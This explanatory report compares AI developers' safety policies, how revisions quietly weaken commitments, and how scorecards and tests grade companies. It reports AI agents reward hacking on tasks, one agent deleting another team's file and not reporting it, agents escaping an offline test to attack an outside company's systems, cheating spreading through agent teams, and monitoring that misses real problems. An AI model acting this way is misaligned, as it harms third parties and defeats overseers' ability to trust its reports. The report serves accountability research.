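| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
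| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

The other four traced revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them, so they have no rate.

### Most changes to existing promises weaken them

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75 per cent, the company weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the policy. That figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of them from Meta's 2026 revision. If they are included, the share falls to a little under half. But a new commitment on another subject does little to help someone who relied on one the company weakened or took out of the policy.

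On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are 33 and 30 per cent. So companies left weakenings out of their accounts of what changed altogether about as often as strengthenings, but they more often described weakenings vaguely.

Some developers describe their changes more clearly than others. Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0 of its framework. Its threshold for AI research had covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. Under the new version, the model must already have been used this way, the figure is gone, and the comparison is with "historical rates". Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months and now promises one at least every twelve, a change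 its changelog calls "adjusting the update cadence". Meta wrote in one clear line that its response to high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."

A developer can weaken a promise over several versions, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause scaling. In 2023 the company committed to pause whenever its safety procedures fell behind. The nearest equivalent in its first major revision, in October 2024, was a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and Zhu found no mention there of the weaker wording. Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training if security fell short. Someone who first compared versions in February 2026 would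 have seen only the last of these changes.

Zhu considers two explanations, both from research on organisations, for why changelogs describe weakenings more vaguely than other changes. The first draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that specialists each saw only part of what their organisation was doing. People who write a changelog may similarly describe the themes they had in mind and lose track of individual commitments. This would explain why accounts are vague, but not why accounts of weakenings are vaguer. The second is that organisations like to display their formal rules to outsiders and talk less about loosening them. This fits the pattern better, but Zhu does not infer intent, since the writers may simply be keen on the new measures they have added.

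### How far to trust the figures

The study's main weakness is that language models did all the independent coding. A Claude model assisted with the first pass and then repeated it three times, fresh instances recoded the disputed cases without seeing the earlier codes, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. Zhu, the only person who coded, also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements. Agreement between Claude models is evidence that they can apply the rules consistently, but human readers might understand the companies' accounts differently. Claude's developer, Anthropic, also wrote two of the revisions studied, which account for 165 of the 392 changes used to calculate the main rates.

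The two models that coded the sample agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether the company had announced them. On announcements, they scored 0.59 and 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The strict rate was still similar, at 52 and 55 per cent on the models' codes for the sample and 58 per cent on Zhu's.

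The lenient rate is less stable than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. The finding that companies fail to identify well over half of their changes clearly is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how many they never mention. The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. When Zhu recalculated them by section, counting a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate was 49 per cent and the lenient rate was 20.

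The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is suggestive but not conclusive. The revisions with an account contained only 54 strengthenings, and Zhu's significance test treats each change as independent, although changes in the same revision share authors. The gap ran in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions. If there were no underlying difference between weakenings and strengthenings, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 7 per cent of the time.

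Nobody has made the same measurement for other regulated documents, so we can't tell whether AI developers are unusually bad at this. The 75 per cent figure for weakenings is more robust, since it stays between 67 and 78 per cent when any one developer is left out.

### The reworded weapons threshold

Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions, including every one since version 3.0. To test what a redline adds, Zhu traced the changes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) to version 3.1. Of 61 commitments, five had changed materially, and four of those had become weaker. Anthropic had called the changes "mostly clarificatory in nature". The redline showed all five, but someone who read only the changelog and the version history would have missed one and learned that another had changed, but not whether it had become stronger or weaker.

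Redlines do not show which edits matter or whether they strengthen a promise. That can be hard to judge. For example, in May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. The table compares the April wording with the wording now in force.

| | April 2026 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" threat actors to obtain and use such weapons | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose skills are the main barrier |
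| Who is using it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Point of comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI of 2023, where the team would need one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Scale of possible harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

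The change in the first row makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that greatly helped a team, but still left it needing a leading specialist, could have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one. The change in the last row makes the threshold easier to reach, since a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19 now counts. The fixed comparison with 2023 helps keep the standard from slipping as people come to take AI assistance for granted. Zhu did not trace this revision, but under the study's rules a commitment that moves in both directions counts as weakened, with a note that the change was mixed.

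The effect became visible in August, when Anthropic reported that its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web. The first half of that finding is close to the old test, but it does not prove that the models had crossed the old threshold, because the help might have been with weapons less destructive than that threshold required. Readers could find out by asking Anthropic whether the models it had in July met the April wording.

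Anthropic plans the same response to this threshold in both texts. But a threshold that is harder to reach delays when the company must respond, although it can always act earlier.

Anthropic said it made the revision "to better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas' online record of companies' policies, says that Anthropic treated the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. That description is hard to accept because, although the new wording is clearer, Anthropic also changed how much help a model must give and how much harm must be possible.

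Mowshowitz thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about Anthropic considering only that one, because a model might make an attack more likely in some other way. He also worries more broadly that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold. He expects companies to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed. But he also wants them to honour thresholds they have come to think are wrong, even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, because the purpose of a commitment is to decide on a response before there is pressure to release. He accepts that a company may sometimes loosen a rule on good evidence, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one.

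Anthropic disclosed the revision in a redline, its changelog and a subsection of the August risk report. In the changelog, it explained why it had revised the threshold but didn't mention that a model now has to do more to reach it. Under Zhu's method, the change would count as partly announced if Anthropic had not published the redline.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Existing laws require companies to explain why they revised a policy, but companies can do this in general terms, and readers also need to know what changed.

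The evidence that lists help is weak. The strict rate was 61 per cent for revisions with a list and 70 per cent for those with a narrative, but with only eight revisions the gap could easily be chance. Longer accounts were hardly better than short ones. The rate tended to be lower where the company listed more items, but Microsoft listed six items and 86 per cent of its changes were still unclear. A list has to cover individual commitments to be much use.

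Zhu thinks a redline would automatically satisfy the proposed duty. That seems too lenient, since in Zhu's own test a redlined revision contained two changes whose direction Anthropic had not stated anywhere. Readers need both a redline and a list of important changes. The redline shows changes that the company overlooked or would prefer not to discuss, and the list separates the important ones from corrections to spelling and dates.

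A company would still decide for itself which changes were material, and Anthropic might have left the weapons threshold off such a list because it considered the change a clarification. A simple remedy would be to require companies to show the old and new wording of every threshold side by side, even when they consider the change immaterial. This would take little work, since even Anthropic's largest revision would need only 86 entries and the company already has both texts.

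In version 3.4 of its scaling policy, Anthropic has promised to record the differences from the previous version in its changelog. But the changelog's entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long. It calls the update "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement.

A list of changes is also of little use if readers cannot get the old text. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but when Zhu looked, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts them, so readers could not check the changelog against them.

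### Trackers

For now, outsiders do much of the work of tracking changes. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. ConductAtlas offers alerts when a company changes its terms. It also rates each provision it records, and gave the reworded weapons threshold a severity of "medium".

A tracker is most useful for alerting readers that a page has changed. Its summary of the change may be wrong or may only repeat the company's description, so readers should compare the two versions themselves. Zhu used trackers to find versions that might exist, but never relied on a tracker alone as evidence that a version existed.

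Zhu's collection saves much of the work. It contains the documents as published, a digital fingerprint of each file that reveals any later changes, and a spreadsheet with the old and new wording of every traced commitment. Readers who doubt that a change weakened a commitment can compare the wording and judge for themselves, and Zhu has promised to correct errors publicly. Zhu also advises researchers who score these policies to name the version they scored and to score the policy again after a revision, since an old score may describe a promise the company no longer makes.

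## How to compare one developer with another

Other developers have scaling policies too, but they don't publish the same set of documents as Anthropic, so a reader has to work out which documents correspond before comparing their contents.

### What the other developers publish

OpenAI's set is the closest to Anthropic's. Its scaling policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels of threshold, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

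In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under Californian and European law. This framework applies to released models, and to internal models only where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI (2026) still calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic similarly separates its voluntary policy from its Frontier Compliance Framework, so a fair comparison compares the two voluntary documents with each other, and the two legal ones likewise.

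OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a risk rating is a finding about one model and one danger. *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, concludes that OpenAI's model Astra has met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's "Critical" describes what a model can do, while Anthropic's "low" describes the danger left after safeguards, so the same model could be rated both.

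OpenAI is also moving towards safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual arguments: the model lacks the dangerous ability, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) could continue. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it was still writing the framework for them.

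OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, added safety cases to the company's process, along with one review before staff can use a research model and another before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that during research OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, monitoring automatically stops a job if the model reaches the internet anyway, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

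A safety case resembles the numbered claims in Anthropic's risk report, but OpenAI's reviews come before a model advances, whereas Anthropic's August report rated models already in use. Reviewing earlier is an advantage if the reviewers are willing to hold a model back. Outsiders can judge their willingness only if OpenAI publishes the arguments or lets someone independent read them.

The table lists the main documents. The versions for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft are the latest Zhu had collected by September 2026.

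| Developer | Document | Version or date | States an overall level of risk? | What outsiders have examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | No | The text, in scorecards |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | No | The framework provides for outside expert input |
| OpenAI | Managing frontier AI risk | 18 November 2026 | No | METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in October |
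| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1 | No | The text, in scorecards; Google's internal AI agents, by METR |
| Meta | Scaling policy | Version 2, 2026 | No | The text, in scorecards; Meta's internal AI agents, by METR |
| xAI | Scaling policy | Fifth version | No | The text, in scorecards |
| Microsoft | Scaling policy | February 2026 | No | The text, in scorecards |

These documents are mostly rulebooks, so they don't rate the current risk, and readers have no other rating to compare with Anthropic's "low". A reader who looked for admissions of catastrophic risk would find the clearest ones from Anthropic and might wrongly conclude that its models were the most dangerous.

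### How a scorecard produces a grade

Scorecards avoid the mismatch by applying the same criteria to every company. Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a research organisation, scored twelve scaling policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published a percentage score for each policy on each criterion, along with quotations from the policy, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

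One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and the median score was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because it describes a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 scored 25 per cent because they mention a related role without describing it properly.

Some criteria count for more than others. If *s* is a company's score on a criterion and *w* is the weight of that criterion, then

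overall score = sum of (*w* × *s*) / sum of *w*

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. The median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use. The gap was largest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent and the median company scored 20.

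The commonest gaps were these:

- Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified. They prepare for a fixed list of dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.
- Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will accept. Words like "severe" and "acceptable" appear without anything measurable behind them.
- For loss of control over AI, companies mostly describe research they would like to do, not safeguards they will use.
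- Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.
- Most leave themselves discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who can veto a decision.

A low percentage does not necessarily mean a company has done badly, because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The gaps still matter for accountability, because nobody can show that a company exceeded a limit it never set. The team concludes that the policies may be better at helping companies learn than at helping outsiders hold companies to account.

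### Two broader indexes

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than scaling policies. Its summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on the American university scale, from A (4 points) to F (0). It assesses six domains: risk assessment, the harm a company's models already do, its safety framework, its preparation for existential dangers, its governance and how much it discloses. Fortune (2025) reports that, for the previous edition, a panel of academics and governance experts examined public material, along with survey answers from five of the eight companies it covered.

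eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic ranked first in July with a C+ and 2.66 points, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, with xAI falling from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, but reviewers found that it and the three companies above it had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can rise in the ranking while weakening one of its most important commitments, because the overall grade combines many measures and the ranking also depends on other companies' grades.

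*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* measures how much companies disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each, and the large developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, scored in between.

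IBM's lead reflects the kind of disclosure that *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rewards. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, especially on disclosing what goes into building a model, where they averaged about five times as many points. This information is useful to business customers and copyright holders, but much less useful for judging whether a developer would stop a dangerous project.

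### How much the weights matter

Anthropic led five of the six domains in the AI Safety Index. OpenAI led the other, risk assessment, with 2.54 points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The Future of Life Institute (2026) credits OpenAI's broader set of tests and its varied work with external testers. A reader who cares mainly about risk assessment might therefore prefer OpenAI, and can work out roughly how heavily they would have to weight that domain for OpenAI to come out ahead.

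This example assumes that the six domains count equally and that Anthropic scored 2.04 on risk assessment, half a point behind OpenAI. The other five domains must then average 2.78 for Anthropic and 2.23 for OpenAI to produce the published totals. The table shows how the totals change as risk assessment gets more weight and the other five domains share the rest.

| Weight of risk assessment | Anthropic | OpenAI | First place |
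|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth (equal weights) | 2.66 | 2.28 | Anthropic |
| One half | 2.41 | 2.38 | Anthropic |
| Three fifths | 2.34 | 2.42 | OpenAI |
| The whole grade | 2.04 | 2.54 | OpenAI |

Anthropic loses first place when risk assessment makes up about 53 per cent of the grade, more than three times its equal share. The weight would have to be even higher if Anthropic were less than half a point behind on risk assessment. Small changes to the weights therefore would not cost Anthropic first place, though they might reorder developers with similar scores lower down the table.

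The choice of criteria can affect a ranking far more than the weighting does. Reweighting the Safety Index's six domains could not put IBM on top, because the index doesn't cover IBM, and it could not show how a company treats the workers who label its data unless the index had assessed that. When two rankings disagree, it helps to compare what they measure before how they calculate their scores.

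### What a grade hides

Every scorecard describes developers as they were on a particular date. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic before version 3.0 replaced its commitment to pause. The Transparency Index of December 2025 assessed Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). All three have since had successors. OpenAI's score will need review soon because the company said in August, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal tests, that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

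Grades also depend on what companies write down. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is, and that a documented commitment may not match what the company does. Anthropic's 75 per cent for having a risk executive is based on its description of the job, and would be the same if the executive had never objected to a release. A developer that searches its records and publishes a fault it finds also gives reviewers more to criticise than one that never looks.

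For example, the Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in the same month that a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an offline test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reviewers could not have known about the attack. They reasonably graded the breadth of OpenAI's tests, but that breadth did not mean that OpenAI could contain the models it was testing.

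The choice of criteria also reflects the judgment of whoever makes it. By comparing AI with aviation and nuclear power, SaferAI assumes that the public is entitled to similar assurance from AI companies. Many people would agree, but a developer could reply that the comparison penalises it for lacking statistics that nobody can yet collect. The Future of Life Institute gives existential safety its own domain, and its president, Max Tegmark, blames poor results on a lack of regulation. Someone worried mainly about fraud or lost jobs would have chosen different criteria.

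The case for grades is that most people will not read the documents. At ten minutes a judgement, repeating the SaferAI exercise would take 130 hours. A journalist or a manager choosing a supplier doesn't have that time, and without a grade they would probably rely on the companies' own publicity. Stelling and colleagues add that developers often respond to public assessment when their reputation affects recruitment or their dealings with regulators. Comparison also makes it harder for a company to call a practice impossible when a competitor has adopted it.

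Scorecards are more useful when they quote the policy text behind each score. A reader can start with the overall grade, go to the domain that matters to them, read the quotation and check that it is still in the current policy.

### Promises and behaviour

Another way to compare developers is to test their models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public record of such tests on 1 December 2026. One test, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures reward hacking, which means cheating to pass the check on a task instead of doing the task. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and kept the test items private so developers could not train on them.

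*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The table sets some of the results beside the July grades.

| Developer | AI Safety Index | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
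|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5: 4.1% each; Opus 5: 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol: 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Grok 4.7: 50.9% |

The two columns partly agree. The companies with the best grades have the models that cheat least, and xAI does badly on both measures. But Google DeepMind has one scaling policy for all its models, and their cheating rates range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Differences in training, size or age must account for that spread. A company's cheating rates are therefore weak evidence of whether its policy is good or bad.

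Small differences between models deserve little attention. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be close to that of OpenAI's best models or nearly twice the published figure. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 per cent is far too large for such uncertainty to explain.

The developers' ranking can also change with the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives cheating rates of 11.4 to 14.1 per cent for three OpenAI models and 7.8 and 9.1 per cent for two Anthropic models, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. The models were older and the tasks were different, so the results don't contradict Gray Swan's, but it would be unwise to treat honesty as a fixed trait of a company. The institute warns that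 its monitor may have missed some cases, so its figures are lower bounds.

It is generally hard to detect when a model exploits a loophole in a task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one. This method is dependable for the planted loopholes, but a model might still find one that nobody planted.

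Agents may also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94 per cent cheated when the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted. A company that runs large teams of agents could therefore have much more cheating than tests of single agents suggest.

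Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI's models rank first. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and environment, so others can check the calculations, but they cannot inspect the private test items.

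Cheating on routine work is relevant to the arguments in a risk report. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. If a developer argued that its model reliably followed instructions, a cheating rate of 50 per cent would be a good reason to doubt that claim. But a rate of 1 per cent would not show that the model was safe with access to sensitive systems, where a single failure could cause serious harm.

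Other tests in the tracker are more relevant to some promises in a scaling policy. Gray Swan also measures how often an attacker gets past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, which is direct evidence of whether a developer's protections work. A single attempt succeeded 2.9 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. But no test of a released model can show whether the company would delay the next one, tell its board about a breach or keep a dangerous model under control before release.

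## How much a non-specialist can understand

Anyone who distrusts a scorecard can read the documents behind it, but a non-specialist will meet four obstacles. The documents are long, they use specialised vocabulary, they often give no standard for interpreting words like "low", and outsiders cannot check many of their claims. Better writing could do a great deal about the length and vocabulary. It could also help supply the missing standards, though that depends too on what the developer has worked out and is willing to disclose. Outsiders would still be unable to check claims whose evidence is secret.

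### Length

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has 21 pages and about 9,000 words. The August risk report has 186 pages, or 74,400 words if a page averages 400. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the risk report takes about 5.2 hours to read.

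| What to read | Words | Time at 238 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling policy, version 3.4 | About 9,000 | 38 minutes |
| August risk report | 74,400 (assuming 400 a page) | 5.2 hours |
| Two risk reports a year | 148,800 | 10.4 hours |
| Four risk reports a year | 297,600 | 20.8 hours |

The August report would take 3.9 hours to read at 300 words a page and 6.5 hours at 500. Reading speed adds more uncertainty, because the estimate assumes 238 words a minute, which is an average for ordinary prose. Someone who has to stop and look up terms might read at half that speed and need more than ten hours.

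The reports also seem to be getting longer. The table of contents in Anthropic's February report ends at page 102. If all twelve developers in Zhu's collection published reports as long and as frequent as Anthropic's, reading them all would take 125 to 250 hours a year.

Few people need to read everything. The summary of findings in the August report is about four pages long and takes about seven minutes to read, while the sixty-odd pages on misalignment take about an hour and forty minutes. Length is therefore less of a problem for readers who already know which section matters to them.

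Research on privacy policies shows that people rarely read the long documents companies give them. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 university students to join a fictitious social network. 74 per cent skipped the privacy policy, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour. The researchers also planted clauses in the terms of service, including one that gave up the user's first-born child as payment, and 98 per cent of the students missed them.

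The comparison with risk reports is limited because a student signing up for a website wants to use the site, not read its policy. People who open a risk report have chosen to do so and will probably read more carefully. The experiment is therefore better evidence that most people will never open a risk report than that they would fail to understand one.

### Vocabulary

Readability formulas give a rough measure of how difficult a text is. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

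grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The definition of "significantly redacted" in the scaling policy has 95 words, 3 sentences and about 170 syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 18, the level of a postgraduate student. The opening of Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company wrote for the general public, has 87 words, 6 sentences and about 146 syllables. Its grade is about 10, the level of a 15- or 16-year-old. These are two short passages on different subjects, so the scores are weak evidence about either document as a whole, but they show that Anthropic can write far more simply for the public.

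Anthropic has also described catastrophic risk plainly to investors. The Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company warned its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Most adults could understand that warning, but the scaling policy defines "dramatic acceleration" in one sentence of more than 90 words with two footnotes.

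A text with a good readability score can still be hard to understand, because the formula uses only the length of sentences and words. For example, "The risk is low" has four one-syllable words and scores about minus 2, below the first year of school, but it may be the hardest sentence in a risk report to interpret.

*A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats* (McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, 2009) gave 749 internet users privacy policies in several formats and asked them questions about the companies' practices. People could not reliably understand the practices in any format, and they did not answer better when the policies had better readability scores. With layered policies, which put a short summary in front of the full text, people answered faster but less accurately. A short summary of a risk report could have the same effect if it leaves out what the reader needs.

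Some of the most misleading terms in the August risk report look like ordinary English. "Expected harm" is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, so it can be low even if the worst outcome is a catastrophe. "Severe" refers only to Anthropic's eight pathways, so a break-in could be severe for the organisation that suffers it without counting as severe in the report. Readers are much less likely to look up "severe" than an obviously technical term like "diffuse sandbagging", the report's heading for models quietly holding back effort across many tasks.

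A writer could fix most of this with definitions and examples, but the scaling policy gives Anthropic little reason to try. Its test for redactions is whether they omit information that "a reasonable external safety researcher" would consider important. Under the policy, outside reviewers must assess whether the report has enough information, how rigorous its reasoning is and whether the redactions are justified, but they don't have to assess whether anyone outside the field could follow it.

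### What "low" is compared with

People, including experts, attach very different numbers to the same words for probability. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate from 1951 that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

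Patients have the same difficulty with medicines. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) randomly assigned 120 heart patients to receive information about the risk of a drug's side effects in either words or numbers.

| Side effect | Actual frequency | Average estimate by patients given a word | Average estimate by patients given a number |
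|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read that pancreatitis was "rare" overestimated the risk 450-fold. Those who saw the risk as a number also guessed far too high, but they came much closer. A vague word like "low" in a company's risk report could therefore frighten some readers and falsely reassure others.

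The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tried to make its probability terms clear by giving them fixed ranges. "Very unlikely", for example, means a probability of no more than 10 per cent. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested these terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. People tended to read them as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range next to the term brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning.

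The headings of Anthropic's August report use "very unlikely", "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "somewhat likely" and "likely". Mowshowitz notes that there is no strict definition of very low, low or medium risk either. If a reader borrowed the climate panel's scale, Anthropic's claim that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" would allow a probability of up to 10 per cent. The invented figures used earlier to illustrate Anthropic's formula put that probability at 1 per cent and the total risk at 0.35. A probability of 10 per cent would fit the same claim but raise the total to 2.15, about six times higher.

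The distinction between "low" and "very low" is easy to miss. In June, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the main text. "Very low" was right, so the two copies of the card with different wording were the versions from before and after the correction. Two months later, the main news was the difference between these labels, which the company itself had confused.

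Readers may also misinterpret a rise in the rating. Anthropic repeated in a later system card that the August rise reflected "increased uncertainty", but the public cannot tell from a one-word rating whether the danger has grown or the company has become less sure of its estimate.

The August report gives numbers in at least one place. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimates the likelihood of a catastrophe from new kinds of biological weapon by multiplying the probabilities that a well-resourced group attempts to make one, that it succeeds, and that the weapon is used or escapes. Anthropic calls the whole sequence "highly unlikely". Its estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Mowshowitz thinks even 1 in 50 is too low.

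These numbers show how wide a range of risks "highly unlikely" can describe. If such a weapon would kill ten million people, the expected toll is 500 deaths per decade at a probability of 1 in 20,000, and 200,000 at 1 in 50. Many people would regard the first as a small risk and the second as an urgent one. The width of the range is also useful information, because it shows how little anyone knows.

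Anthropic could add a comparison with a familiar danger wherever it has an estimate. For misalignment, it would first need a number, or at least a range, and it may not believe it can defend one. Still, Anthropic evidently has some reason for choosing "low" over "medium", and it could explain in ordinary language what would have made it choose "medium".

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Mowshowitz, who follows AI closely, wrote a 12,346-word commentary on the August report but found several of the report's claims "hard to evaluate as an outsider". One was that Anthropic's experiments in deliberately producing misaligned models suggest it would notice if the same problem arose by accident. Another was that its actual training was unlikely to have produced such a problem. A non-specialist can understand these claims without being able to judge whether they are true.

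The description of Anthropic's monitoring is another example. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, AI monitors scan records of what the models do inside the company. A second stage then removes likely false alarms, and researchers read about 50 of the remaining records a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the real problems.

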